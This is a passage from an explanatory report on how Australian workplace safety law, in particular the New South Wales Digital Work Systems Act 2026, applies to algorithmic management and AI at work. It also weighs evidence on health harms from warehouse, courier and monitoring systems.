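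Automated dismissal raises a different problem, because employers may lawfully do things that distress people. Under the New South Wales code, dismissal counts as "reasonable management action" when a manager carries it out lawfully and reasonably. A bad process can still be a hazard, because the hazards in the Commonwealth code include missing or inadequate procedures for decisions that affect workers. An app that locks a driver out overnight without giving reasons or allowing an appeal would fit that description.

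Amanda Rishworth, the federal workplace relations minister, described a less extreme case in July 2026. A system had generated a warning to a retail worker with 20 years' service over a couple of wrongly scanned items. The safety duty might require the employer to have a manager check such warnings before workers receive them. It would not cover whether this worker deserved the warning, and a worker who loses a job unfairly has to rely on employment law to get it back.

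Job loss to automation is the most difficult case. Comcare's *Job insecurity* links insecure work to psychological distress, but its examples are types of contract, such as casual, seasonal and gig work, and it does not mention automation. *Why insecure work is finally being recognised as a health hazard* (Vassiley, 2022) describes how Western Australia became the first state to recognise insecure work as a health hazard. The Commonwealth code comes closer to addressing automation under "poor organisational change management", which includes failing to consider health and safety when cutting staff or introducing new technology. That covers how an employer makes the cuts, but leaves open whether the decision to make them can itself be a hazard.

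### The notice to the University of Technology Sydney

A 2025 university restructure unrelated to AI came close to answering this question. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS) began a cost-cutting programme in late 2024, aiming for a $94 million surplus by 2029. The student magazine Vertigo reported that by June 2025, SafeWork NSW had demanded information from UTS after an anonymous complaint about how the university consulted staff.

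On 2 September UTS invited about 800 staff to meetings the next day about the possible loss of 150 academic jobs. It planned to release its proposal on 4 September. SafeWork NSW issued a prohibition notice on 2 September, saying that what the university had done and planned to do exposed staff to "a serious and imminent risk of psychological harm". Vertigo cited press reports that the regulator objected to the unexpected meeting invitations and to language that made the cuts sound final.

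*Recent developments in work health and safety law* (Betzien, Gillman and Gamlin, 2025) explains that inspectors may issue a notice to stop an activity if they reasonably believe it involves a serious risk to health or safety because someone is about to be exposed to a hazard. Regulators had traditionally used these notices against physical dangers, and Betzien and colleagues knew of no earlier notice against a redundancy process.

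UTS had to cancel the meetings and hold back the proposal. The regulator ordered it to consult staff as the law and its workplace agreements required, and to include measures for psychosocial risks in any later release. In *UTS forced to urgently pause job cut plan after rare SafeWork NSW prohibition* (2025), the National Tertiary Education Union welcomed the pause. In Times Higher Education's *‘Irreconcilable’ pressures as watchdog derails UTS restructure*, the vice-chancellor, Andrew Parfitt, complained of competing demands from several regulators, saying "we're pulled in so many different ways".

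SafeWork NSW soon ended the pause by lifting the notice after talks with the university, reportedly because it was satisfied with changes to how UTS would communicate with staff (Pillay, *SafeWork NSW and the High Court are reshaping redundancy*). Later that month UTS published its restructure, which still involved job losses and merged the law and business faculties. Lawyers Weekly's *UTS to merge law, business faculties as part of proposed restructure* reports that the university promised to make no final decisions until consultation ended. According to HR Leader, staff at Macquarie, another Sydney university, also obtained a SafeWork notice.

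The reported orders dealt with timing, wording and consultation, and none required UTS to keep a job. The university could go ahead with the restructure once it had improved these. Pillay thinks an employer cannot eliminate the psychosocial risks of a restructure and must minimise them instead. Strictly speaking, an employer could eliminate them by keeping everyone. To avoid having to do that, it would have to argue that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk, or that the duty does not govern how many people a business employs. No court ruled on either argument before the dispute ended.

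A bank that replaced 150 call-centre workers with AI agents could therefore expect similar treatment. An inspector might stop a rushed announcement and make the bank consult properly, which would give staff time to suggest retraining or slower cuts. The UTS notice gives little reason to think the inspector could make the bank keep the workers.

### The objection that safety law makes unfairness a medical matter

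A worker monitored by software all day may simply think the monitoring is wrong, but to use the safety duty, the worker has to present it as a risk to health. This can distort the dispute. People who bear bad treatment calmly may seem to have a weaker case than those who become ill, and the employer can respond to a complaint about surveillance with resilience training. It may also be hard to say where the duty stops, since nearly every management decision upsets somebody.

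Defenders of the safety route can answer many of these objections. Nobody needs a diagnosis to raise a hazard, because the safety duty does not depend on an injury. In New South Wales and Victoria, the employer must try to change the work before relying on resilience courses. The rules also have limits, since New South Wales guidance protects reasonable management action and Belgian law requires an objective danger.

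Fairness and health sometimes overlap. The code's controls for poor organisational justice are largely rules of fair treatment, such as transparent procedures, achievable standards and a way to appeal against decisions. An employer that adopts them to protect health also treats people more fairly.

This reply is convincing for the warehouse, where the targets both injure workers and are unfair to them. It does not help someone whose employer secretly reads their messages without making them ill. Stretching the evidence of harm to cover such cases would make the duty less credible where the danger is real. Unions already use other methods alongside the duty. The Trades Hall guide advises representatives to negotiate limits on digital systems in workplace agreements, including a ban on disciplinary decisions by technology.

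### A fairness test outside safety law

In *Drawing the Line*, published in October 2026, the Human Technology Institute, a research centre at UTS, recommends amending the Fair Work Act 2009, Australia's main employment statute, so that monitoring must be "fair and reasonable". This remedy for surveillance would not depend on proving a risk to health. In an earlier report, Human Technology Institute (2026), the institute defined worker surveillance as the use of technology to monitor workers in order to manage or influence their behaviour and make decisions about work, and accepted that some monitoring is reasonable.

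Workers could take privacy complaints to the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal. Industry awards and workplace agreements could add more detailed protections. After consulting the public and regulators, a minister could ban surveillance products that pose an unacceptable risk to workers' rights.

The institute does not think that a worker's agreement makes monitoring fair. Its policy specialist Sarah Sacher argued in Information Age's *Laws not keeping pace with workplace surveillance* that employment contracts are often vague about what the employer will monitor, and that people cannot consent freely when their job is at stake. The federal Privacy Act also leaves gaps, because it does not specifically address workplace surveillance and exempts some uses of employee records by private employers.

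Under this test, a company that secretly logged its accountants' keystrokes would have to justify the logging even if it had not distressed anyone. The proposal has not become law. Victoria's government proposed narrower rules in July 2026, including a ban on using biometric data to read workers' emotions.

In UTS's *Workers are invisible bystanders in the adoption of AI*, the institute suggested a general duty of care for AI equivalent to workplace safety obligations, so it does not treat fairness law as a replacement for safety law. Under fairness law, a worker can complain to a tribunal only about monitoring they know about or suspect, which is a serious limit when so few people know what their employer uses. Under safety law, an inspector can examine a system without waiting for a complaint, but would need to connect it to a risk to health.

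## Evidence on whether management by software harms workers

The case for regulating AI through workplace safety duties assumes that AI at work creates health risks. Most of the research concerns algorithmic management, and it gives this assumption uneven support. Large surveys find somewhat worse health among workers monitored and directed by software, and warehouse injury records suggest that faster, more repetitive work causes more strains. Few studies can separate the effects of the software from those of the rest of the job.

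### How common algorithmic management is

The highest figures for the use of management software come from the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers. In the United States, 90% of managers said their firm had at least one tool for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. The share averaged 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and was 40% in Japan.

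Workers report much less management by software. In *OSH Pulse 2025*, Belli and De Keulenaer (2025) surveyed 25,688 workers across the EU by telephone for EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. Of these workers, 27% said their organisation used digital technology to allocate tasks or shifts automatically, and 25% said it used technology to monitor their work and behaviour. Eurofound's *A new world of work* reports even lower figures, with a computer program monitoring the performance of 17% of European workers to a large or some extent, and setting working times for 10%.

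The surveys measure different things. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, counted a firm as using management software if it had any one of 15 tools, including ordinary scheduling software. Its list also includes tools that track fatigue, so its totals combine possible hazards with possible protections. In surveys of workers, people can report only the systems they know about.

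In Belli and De Keulenaer's survey, 48% said digital technology set the speed or pace of their work, and 28% said it increased their workload. Of the managers who used software to manage workers, 27% told the OECD that workers' physical and mental health was inadequately protected. These figures reflect opinions about risk and do not show how many people became ill.

### Surveys that measured health

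In the largest recent health study, *The association between core functions of algorithmic management and work-related health problems* (2026), Müller, Danailova and colleagues used 2022 interviews with 27,242 European workers. For each worker, they counted how many of three functions the employer's technology performed: monitoring, allocating work, and collecting performance ratings from customers or others. They compared these counts with five health problems that workers said their jobs had caused or made worse.

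Each extra function raised the odds of a problem by 6% to 11%. Odds are the number of people with a problem divided by the number without it, so the share of people affected rises by a smaller percentage than the odds do. The odds of headaches and eyestrain rose by 11% per function. If 30% of workers with none of the functions had these symptoms, the model would predict about 37% among otherwise similar workers with all three. The odds of stress, depression or anxiety rose by 6% per function, so a starting share of 25% would become about 28% with all three.

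When the researchers tested the three functions together, only monitoring was associated with all five problems. Automatic allocation had no clear link to stress or fatigue. The average also overstates the result for accidents, because a more detailed model showed a significant link only in Greece and Sweden.

Müller and colleagues adjusted their results for time pressure, lack of autonomy and three other sources of stress. If software harms people by making them hurry, this adjustment removes part of that harm from the results. But they did not adjust for job insecurity or lack of support, and employers that use these systems may also offer less job security and support, which could make the software look more harmful than it is.

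Studies of heavily managed workers find larger differences. *Algorithmic management is associated with psychological distress, musculoskeletal pain, and occupational accidents* (Nilsson, Bodin and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 978 drivers and warehouse workers in Sweden. The researchers scored each person's exposure on up to 12 questions and compared the highest third of the scale with the lowest. After adjustment for age, income, type of contract and other factors, severe psychological distress was 2.12 times as common in the high group, accidents that led to sick leave were 1.92 times as common, and frequent muscle and joint pain was 1.54 times as common. The difference in sleep problems was too small to rule out chance.

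Only 84 people were in the high group, so the estimates are imprecise, and the true ratio for accidents could plausibly be anywhere from 1.22 to 3.01. The researchers also recruited through Facebook and Instagram, and workers with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. Among warehouse workers alone, only distress and accidents had a clear link.

*Algorithmic management and psychosocial risks at work* (Bowdler, Lahti and colleagues, 2026) summarises a review of 39 studies from 2022 to 2024, which often found that algorithmic management increased the demands on workers while reducing their autonomy and support. It also reports an EU-OSHA analysis in which each step up in intensity was associated with 16.5% more health problems. That analysis used the same survey as Müller and colleagues, so the two are not independent evidence.

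Bowdler and colleagues found signs that involving workers in a system's design and explaining how it works reduced the harm. They found only limited, mostly theoretical evidence that algorithmic management improves workers' health, and called for longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time. Müller and Nilsson each questioned people only once, so neither study can show whether the software came before the health problem.

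### Amazon's injury rates

Injury records avoid some of the problems of surveys because employers must log each case when it happens. American employers have to record any work injury or illness that needs more than first aid or keeps someone from their regular job. Researchers calculate the number of cases per 100 full-time equivalent workers, counting every 2,000 hours of work a year as one worker.

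The Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025) applies this method to the records that Amazon sent to the US safety regulator. The centre is a coalition of unions that campaigns against the company, but anyone can check its arithmetic. Amazon reported 39,062 cases in its warehouses and delivery facilities in 2024, and its staff worked the equivalent of 649,293 full-time jobs:

39,062 ÷ 649,293 × 100 = 6.0 cases per 100 full-time workers

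Dividing by Amazon's average headcount of 819,757 would give only 4.8, because many of its employees worked less than a full year of full-time hours. The same calculation for each type of case shows what changed after 2020:

| Type of case | Cases in 2020 | Rate per 100 | Cases in 2024 | Rate per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker missed work | 11,084 | 2.6 | 7,624 | 1.2 |
| Worker moved to lighter duties | 13,905 | 3.3 | 29,070 | 4.5 |
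| Other recordable cases | 2,708 | 0.6 | 2,368 | 0.4 |
| All cases | 27,697 | 6.6 | 39,062 | 6.0 |

The table shows why Amazon and its critics describe the same records so differently. Amazon emphasises injuries that cause missed work, and that rate fell by more than half. The union coalition also counts moves to lighter duties as serious, and the combined rate hardly changed, from 5.9 to 5.7. Injuries may have become milder, or Amazon may have become better at finding light work for injured people, but the totals don't show which happened.

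In the facilities that Amazon classed as general warehouses, the 2024 rate for these two types of case was 5.9 per 100, compared with 3.0 in other companies' warehouses. Amazon prefers to compare itself with the official average for warehouses with more than 1,000 employees, which the coalition puts at 5.4 for all recordable cases. But Amazon employs 79% of the people in that category, so the average largely reflects its own rate. The National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, removed Amazon from the average and calculated an overall rate of 3.8 for other large warehouses, compared with 6.5 for Amazon (The Nation, 2024).

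Amazon replies that its warehouses in this comparison have 1,400 employees on average, so large sites are the right benchmark. That justifies comparing by size, but the average should still exclude Amazon's own cases. Amazon does better in its courier operations, where it reported a rate of 6.3 in 2023 against an industry average of 9.7. According to Amazon, the recordable rate in its US warehouses fell by a further 16% in 2025, although the rate of injuries that caused missed work did not change.

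### Whether the pace causes the injuries

A high injury rate does not show that software caused the injuries, because Amazon's warehouses may handle different goods or its managers may record more minor injuries. The US Senate's health and labour (HELP) committee, chaired by Bernie Sanders, investigated the reasons for 18 months. Its majority staff interviewed 135 workers for the committee's report, *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024). The staff concluded that Amazon tracked workers' speed closely, disciplined those who were too slow, and knew that its pace injured people.

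The committee's most useful evidence came from Project Soteria, an internal study that Amazon started in 2020. It examined two temporary pandemic policies, under which Amazon gave workers more time off and stopped disciplining those who missed speed requirements. The study found that both policies lowered the risk of injury and recommended keeping them, but company leaders refused because of the possible effect on productivity, according to ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*.

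Soteria comes closer to an experiment than the surveys do, because Amazon changed its discipline policy while workers kept doing similar work. But the pandemic also changed staffing, how far apart people worked and their willingness to see a doctor. Amazon says that its economists found the study flawed, and that a judge in Washington state ruled that regulators had not shown that its pace of work was hazardous.

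A second internal project, Elderwand, set a limit on how many times pickers could repeat their movements without risking back injuries. The committee says that workers regularly exceeded the limit and that Amazon declined to impose it. Amazon says Elderwand was a trial of forced breaks that did not work. Both accounts could be true, since the failure of short breaks does not show that a lower limit on repetitions would fail.

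Amazon's main argument is that its deliveries became faster over five years while its injury rate fell. It attributes the faster deliveries to keeping goods closer to customers, which makes delivery speed a poor measure of how fast each picker has to work. To test the committee's claim, researchers would need to compare individual pick rates with injuries.

The union coalition points to injuries during busy periods. Amazon recorded 1,032 serious injuries in the week of its Prime Day sale in July 2024, up from 770 the week before. Part of the rise may come from extra staff and overtime, so we would need the rate per hour worked to tell whether the work had become more dangerous.

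### What happened in warehouses with robots

Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, compared Amazon warehouses that used robots with those that did not. Their data covered more than 140 sites, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. Robots were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries (those that made people miss work) and 77% more non-severe ones, such as sprains and repetitive strain.

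The researchers attribute both results to changes in the job. Robots took over heavy lifting and long walks, leaving people to repeat a narrower set of movements more quickly. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) reports that the team also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. People at robotic sites found the work less exhausting, but some reported pick rates two to three times as high as at traditional sites. The rise in non-severe injuries was sharpest in busy periods.

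The overall effect depends on how common each type of injury was before the robots arrived. Suppose, with invented figures, that a traditional warehouse has two severe and three non-severe injuries per 100 workers. Applying the study's percentages gives 1.2 severe and 5.3 non-severe injuries, so the total rises from 5 to 6.5 even though severe injuries fall. A safety regulator could reasonably welcome the robots and still require the company to lower the pace of work.

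The Strategic Organizing Center's *Amazon's 'Safe' New Robot Won't Fix Its Worker Injury Problem* cites earlier company records, from 2016 to 2019, that appear to contradict this finding. In those records, serious injuries were more common at sites with robots. Both results could be true if the records counted injuries that moved workers to lighter duties as serious, as the Center does in its own analysis. Neither result isolates the effect of software, because the sites with robots also had different layouts and targets.

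### Couriers and pay per task

Couriers paid for each delivery earn nothing while they wait at a restaurant or a red light, and a late delivery may lower the rating that decides who gets the next order. *From algorithmic efficiency to cascading health burdens*, a 2026 study of food delivery riders, argues that short delivery windows push riders to behave dangerously in traffic. It also cites earlier research in which people paid per task had worse health than salaried workers, partly because they skipped rest.

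The study analysed text, which can show what riders worry about but not how often they crash. A stronger test would compare crashes per hour on the road for couriers paid hourly and couriers paid per delivery, in the same city and weather. In Nilsson and colleagues' Swedish survey, drivers with moderate or high exposure to algorithmic management reported more accidents, but the survey excluded platform workers, so it provides little evidence about pay per task.

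Apps can also make a courier's job easier. *Algorithmic management and gig workers' workplace wellbeing* notes that apps can help riders plan better routes, but that constant monitoring and rising targets speed up the work. Choosing their own hours may give workers less freedom than it seems to. *Algorithmic Management and Gig-Worker Sentiment over Time*, which includes a systematic review of platform work, finds that task allocation, changing prices and ratings still influence workers' decisions.

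### Safety benefits

Some of the same technology also protects workers. The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, concludes in *World Day for Safety and Health at Work 2025* (2025) that automation and smart monitoring can prevent injuries and reduce exposure to hazards. In Belli and De Keulenaer's survey, 18% of EU workers said their employer used digital devices to monitor noise, dust, chemicals or similar hazards around them, while only 7% said devices tracked their own heart rate, blood pressure or posture.

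Amazon says its software now directs workers to pick and store goods between shoulder and mid-thigh height, which has reduced the cumulative force on the lower back by an average of 5%. Its delivery vans have cameras that detect unsafe driving and give drivers advice at their next stop. These measures could plausibly make work safer, but the 5% figure doesn't measure back injuries. The van cameras also monitor drivers, and monitoring was the function most consistently linked to poor health in the European data.

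A fatigue alert can stop a tired driver from crashing, but only if the driver can rest without losing pay or missing a target. A company should therefore count crashes and near misses before and after it introduces the alerts, and ask drivers whether they felt able to stop.

### Supervising AI agents

The surveys above measured what happens when software directs people, so their results do not directly apply to people who supervise AI agents. A dispatcher who checks an agent's changes to 60 delivery routes might type less but have to stay alert for rare mistakes, and might be blamed for any they miss. Under the demand-control model, this could be a high-strain job if the dispatcher cannot slow the agent down.

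Fear of losing one's job to AI may add to the strain. *The impact of perceived algorithmic management on employees' physical and mental health*, a 2026 study, examines whether algorithmic management affects health by frustrating workers' autonomy and making them anxious about being replaced by AI. These pressures differ from the workload of supervising an AI agent, which a company could assess by recording how many decisions each person reviews in an hour, how often the agent interrupts them, and how many errors they miss late in a shift.

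### Why causation is hard to show

People are not randomly assigned to algorithmic management. In the Swedish sample, high exposure was more common among workers born outside the OECD countries and those with less education, who may have had more dangerous jobs anyway. However, workers whom a system injures may quit before a researcher reaches them, which would make the system look safer than it is.

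Employers hold most of the data that could show whether management by software harms workers, such as when they changed a target, who received a warning and who reported pain. The Senate committee obtained only 285 documents from Amazon in 18 months, and nearly half were training materials for first-aid staff. Workers know much less about the systems, so surveys may misclassify some of them as managed or not managed by software.

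Companies also tend to introduce software along with other changes, such as new buildings, robots or staff cuts. Installing the software at some sites before others could separate its effect from theirs. Suppose a company has 20 similar warehouses and installs new target-setting software in ten of them, chosen at random. Over the next year, injuries rise from 5.0 to 6.0 per 100 workers at those ten sites and from 5.0 to 5.3 at the rest. The estimated effect of the software is 0.7 additional injuries per 100 workers, because injuries also rose by 0.3 at the sites without it.

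### How much evidence the duty requires

A safety duty does not require a business to wait for such an experiment, because a psychosocial hazard only has to be something that "may" cause harm. Existing studies are easily enough to show that close monitoring and machine-set pace may do so. Müller and colleagues recommend that psychosocial risk assessments include algorithmic management.

Deciding what to do about a hazard takes more evidence, and how much depends on the cost of the control. Suppose a call centre logs every pause its staff take and shows the log to supervisors. Müller and colleagues found only a modest link between monitoring and stress, but that is enough to justify hiding the log from supervisors, which would cost almost nothing. For a hospital that uses software to allocate shifts, returning to manual rosters would be expensive, and the same study found no clear link between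 automatic allocation and stress. An inspector would need evidence from that hospital, such as a run of short breaks between night shifts, and could then ask for a limit on those shifts before asking the hospital to abandon the software.

A regulator that prosecutes must prove the risk beyond reasonable doubt, and an average from 27,000 European workers is weak evidence of the risk in one Sydney warehouse. Scanner records, injury reports and interviews from that warehouse would be much stronger evidence, especially if they showed that injuries rose after the company raised its targets.

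## The New South Wales duty on digital work systems

New South Wales is the first Australian state to name AI in its workplace safety law. The Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 adds a line about AI to the general duty and creates a separate duty for systems that allocate work. Parliament passed the Act in February 2026, but neither change takes effect until the safety regulator publishes guidelines on a different part of the Act.

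### From a compensation bill to a separate Act

The idea for the duty came from a select committee of the state's upper house, which Parliament set up in 2020 to study technology and work. The committee took 53 submissions, held seven public hearings and visited an Amazon distribution centre, according to the NSW Government. In 2022 it recommended that the government consider using safety law to regulate how software, platforms and apps allocate work. According to *NSW Parliament passes WHS Digital Work System Duty*, by the law firm Hamilton Locke, the committee also wanted these systems to comply with industrial awards and agreements and to share work fairly, but the Act includes neither aim.

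The Greens tried to add a digital duty to an industrial relations bill in June 2025 and lost the vote. In August the Labor government put a shorter version into a workers compensation bill. HSF Kramer's *Further WHS reforms use of AI and automation in NSW* records that the definition at that stage covered software as well as algorithms, AI, automation and online platforms. According to *AI related changes coming to NSW Work Health and Safety laws*, by the law firm Mallesons, opposition parties and professional bodies attacked the compensation measures, which would have limited claims for psychological injury. The bill therefore aimed both to prevent psychological harm from software and to make such harm harder to claim for. Mallesons reports that Parliament passed compensation changes without any safety provisions on 18 November 2025, and that Sophie Cotsis, the industrial relations minister,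 introduced the digital duty as a separate bill the next day.

The new bill was narrower than the August version. It left out "software", because critics feared the word would cover email and messaging systems. It also limited the duty on allocating work to "workers", where the earlier clause had protected "any person". The lower house narrowed it again. The text that Cotsis introduced, NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2025* (2025), required businesses to consider "discriminatory practices". The version that the lower house sent on, NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026), required them to consider only "unlawful" ones.

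The upper house then added public consultation on the guidelines, a second review of the law and the delayed start. Both houses had agreed on the text by the end of 12 February 2026, and the bill received assent on 18 February as Act No 5 of 2026, according to NSW Parliament.

### The text of the duties

The Act defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform" but does not define any of those four terms. In ordinary use, an algorithm is a set of steps that turns information into a result, so that term alone covers much software. Mallesons' *New AI related changes to NSW Work Health and Safety laws* calls the scope of the definition a key unresolved issue and warns businesses that it may cover more of their staffing systems than they expect.

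Section 19 of the state's safety statute sets out the primary duty, and section 19(3) lists some of what it includes, such as safe machinery and safe systems of work. The 2026 amending Act adds paragraph (c1) to that list. It requires a business to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that workers' health and safety is "not put at risk from the use of digital work systems". This covers every use, whether the system assigns tasks, monitors workers or steers a forklift. The paragraph protects the same workers as the rest of the primary duty. SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)* describes them as people the business engages or causes others to engage, and people whose work it influences or directs.

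Section 21A(1) covers only the allocation of work. It requires a business to ensure, to the same standard, that work allocation by a digital work system it uses does not put a worker's health and safety at risk. The duty applies even if the business rents its rostering system from a supplier, because it still "uses" the system.

Section 21A(2) then requires the business to consider whether allocating work in this way creates or results in any of these risks:

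- excessive or unreasonable workloads
- excessive or unreasonable metrics for assessing and tracking workers' performance
- excessive or unreasonable monitoring or surveillance
- unlawful discrimination in practices or decisions

This subsection only requires a business to consider the four risks, but it does not contain the words "reasonably practicable", so even a small business must consider all of them. Section 21A does not ban heavy workloads or strict metrics outright. A business breaches section 21A(1) only if it leaves workers' health or safety at risk when it could reasonably have done more. The Act does not define an "excessive" workload or metric. Mallesons suggests that employers start with the existing codes on psychosocial hazards and fatigue.

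This scheme only partly covers discrimination, because discrimination can be unlawful without making anyone ill. The business would have to consider discrimination under section 21A(2), but section 21A(1) would require it to act only if someone's health or safety was at risk.

Breaching the duty carries the same penalties as breaching other safety duties. For a business, the maximum fine in the most serious category is $11,150,183, according to Hamilton Locke.

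### What is in force

Only three items in the Act's schedule took effect on assent. They concern the guidelines that will govern a new power for union officials with safety entry permits to require a business to help them inspect a digital work system. Everything else, including sections 19(3)(c1) and 21A, will not take effect until the government proclaims a start date.

That date must be at least one month after the guidelines come out. SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* sets out two rounds of talks with selected groups, then four to six weeks of public consultation on a draft. As of June 2026, SafeWork NSW had not published the draft, and there appears to have been no proclamation by early December.

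A business can meet the duties without the guidelines. For example, it can check its roster for excessive workloads without knowing what a union official may inspect. But Parliament tied the duties to the guidelines, so any delay over union access also delays the duty on workloads.

Because of the delay, the duties may never start. The next state election is due in March 2027, and the opposition Coalition parties have promised to repeal the changes if they win. Even if SafeWork NSW released a draft in mid-December 2026, four weeks of consultation and the one-month wait would mean the duties could start no earlier than mid-February, assuming no time was spent considering the responses. For now, the older primary duty governs algorithms in New South Wales.

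### An automated roster in home care

In *Putting Safety First in the Digital Age*, its statement on the bill's passage, the NSW Government named home care workers among those who would benefit. It said it had heard of workers "pressured to rush care" for clients of the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people.

Suppose a home care provider uses software to build its workers' rosters. The figures here are invented. The software gives a worker nine visits of 45 minutes, with ten minutes to drive between clients. That makes 405 minutes of care and 80 minutes of driving, or just over eight hours. But the software ignores traffic, and each drive takes 17 minutes, so the day lasts about nine hours before any break. The worker can make up the extra 56 minutes by speeding, skipping lunch, or lifting a client without waiting for a second person to help.

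The software is clearly a digital work system, and it allocates work, so both new provisions would apply. The provider would have to consider all four risks:

- **Workload.** The workers' phones already record when each visit starts and ends. Comparing those times with the roster would reveal the missing 56 minutes.
- **Metrics.** The app scores punctuality and offers the best shifts to workers with high scores. It therefore penalises people for traffic.
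- **Monitoring.** The app uses location data to confirm each visit, which protects a client whose worker fails to arrive. Following the worker through a lunch break is harder to justify.
- **Discrimination.** Workers who decline evening visits also lose points, which may leave parents of young children with fewer shifts. State law prohibits some discrimination against people with caring responsibilities.

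Correcting the travel times would cost little, but the corrected roster would show that the provider is short of staff. Its 60 workers each run over by 56 minutes a day, which adds up to 56 hours, or seven eight-hour shifts. Workers have been making up that time by giving up breaks and rushing. Grouping visits by suburb might close part of the gap. If it cut each drive to 12 minutes, each worker's daily overrun would fall from 56 minutes to 16. The number of extra shifts the provider must then pay for depends on what is reasonably practicable.

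The provider could not avoid the section by having a coordinator approve the roster, because section 21A(2) covers allocation "by or using" a digital work system. A rushed lift can also injure the client, whose position is weaker because the new provisions protect only workers. The client would have to rely on the general duty that a business owes to other people its work affects.

### Harder cases

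Suppose a call centre has software that records its employees' screens and scores their calls, while a supervisor assigns the work by hand. Section 21A does not apply, because the software does not allocate work. Surveillance is on the list in section 21A(2), but only where it results from the allocation of work. Paragraph (c1) does apply, because the business uses the software, so the call centre must control the risks but does not have to consider each item on the list. If the call centre later gave the best shifts to employees with high scores, section 21A would apply as well.

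Müller and colleagues found that monitoring was more consistently linked to health problems than automatic allocation was. This suggests that Parliament was wrong to give the more detailed duty to allocation rather than monitoring.

Suppose a café manager enters expected sales in a spreadsheet, and a formula assigns named staff to shifts. The formula follows fixed steps, so it is literally an algorithm. The manager could argue that "algorithm" should be read in light of the words beside it, which suggest something more elaborate, and that Parliament dropped "software" to keep ordinary office tools out. The literal reading seems stronger here, because a safety statute exists to prevent harm and ten shifts in a row are just as tiring when a simple formula assigns them. Even on that reading, a formula that only adds up hours would not be covered, because it does not allocate anything.

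Whether something is a digital work system hardly matters for the café's safety duty, because the primary duty already covers a manager who draws up a dangerous roster with pen and paper. It matters more for the union power, which depends on that classification.

Section 21A applies to an AI agent only when the agent allocates work to people. Suppose each employee of an insurer decides 40 claims a day, of which 30 are simple and 10 are difficult. The insurer gives the simple claims to an agent and sets each employee a quota of 25 difficult ones a day. The section does not apply when the agent settles a claim itself, but when it passes a difficult claim to an employee, the insurer must consider whether the workload is excessive. The number of claims alone would be misleading, because each employee now handles fewer claims but two and a half times as many difficult ones.

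Both provisions would cover the delivery company's agent. Section 21A covers the sixth consecutive night shift because it was an allocation of work. Paragraph (c1) would apply to the postponed brake inspection, which allocated no work to the driver but put the driver at risk through the use of AI. Neither provision would cover a cyclist hit by the van, who, like the home care client, would depend on the general duty to other people. An agent that leaked customers' bank details would usually raise no safety issue.

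Cotsis told Parliament that when a business delegates tasks to a harmful algorithm, "managers are responsible for the human impact", but the text places the duty on the business. Like the older duty, this one does not depend on intent. The text does not specify how closely the business must check what an agent does.

### Whether the Act adds anything

The government conceded much of the case against its bill when Cotsis said that the existing primary duty "already captures risks associated with digital technologies". Cotsis said the change would remove any ambiguity. The law firm Hamilton Locke also thinks the primary duty always covered these risks, and Holding Redlich, another law firm, takes a similar view. But Warren (2026), a Labor MP, called the old law "not fit for purpose" in *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2025*. Cotsis's reading is better because section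 19 already required safe systems of work, and a roster is part of a system of work whether a person or a program draws it up.

Some critics think naming the technology could do harm. Mallesons asks whether adding detail to the primary duty might make it less adaptable. This risk seems small, because the list in section 19(3) is not exhaustive and the general words would still cover a technology outside the definition.

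HRD's *NSW passes controversial Digital Work Systems Bill amid warnings from safety experts* contains a more practical objection. Employers may end up with more audits and paperwork but no better control of hazards, and may concentrate on the technology when the harm comes from targets, staffing and management. The home care provider, for example, could easily pay for a thorough audit of its algorithm and still be seven shifts short.

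Supporters reply that the Act changes what businesses look for. LSJ's *New WHS duties for digital work systems in NSW*, an article for the state's lawyers, says the Act makes allocating work by algorithm "a regulated safety risk rather than a neutral business tool". Pekarek and Healy argue that the Act shifts the burden onto businesses to ensure their systems are safe.

Some evidence suggests that naming the risk changes the advice businesses get. Hamilton Locke has told clients to assess their rostering, performance-monitoring and productivity software against the four risks, even though the duties have not started. Mallesons recommends an audit of every digital system that allocates work. A home care provider that took this advice would probably find its missing travel time. But the advice does not show that the duties will reduce injuries, and nobody can measure that effect until the duties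 begin. Safe Work Australia's guidance of July 2026, which did not need a new statute, also names many of the same hazards.

Section 21A(2) would matter most after something has gone wrong. A business legally required to consider the four risks could hardly argue that it had never thought of its roster as a hazard. An inspector could ask what it concluded about each risk, and a business with no answer would struggle to show that it had done what was reasonably practicable.

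### Support and opposition

Cotsis argued that harm comes from the way businesses design, deploy and manage digital systems and "does not arise from the technology itself". She said the duty would not restrict which systems a business could adopt. The government also pointed to more than 366 incidents involving food delivery riders, including seven deaths in the state. Those figures show the work is dangerous, but not how many incidents resulted from an app's deadlines or penalties.

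Unions NSW, which represents the state's unions, called the Act a "landmark victory for workers". The SDA, the shop and warehouse union, said in *Shop and warehouse workers welcome new digital safety laws* that digital systems "are not exempt from safety laws". It published a member's complaint that a "fill window" had shrunk from three and a half hours to three, with fewer staff. The primary duty would cover that cut whether a digital system or a human manager made it. The Greens thought the bill did not go far enough and also wanted changes to workplace surveillance law.

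Business groups mostly criticised the union access power. Their main complaint about the duty was that New South Wales was acting alone. Business NSW's *Heavy-handed AI rules set to slug NSW business* called on the government to keep to its agreement with other governments on consistent safety laws, delay the bill for consultation, and review the law after a year. The final Act includes a review and requires consultation on the guidelines. A company with warehouses in Sydney and Brisbane may have some extra paperwork, but Queensland has the same underlying duty, so a roster that meets the duty in one state should normally meet it in the other.

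### Whether other governments are following

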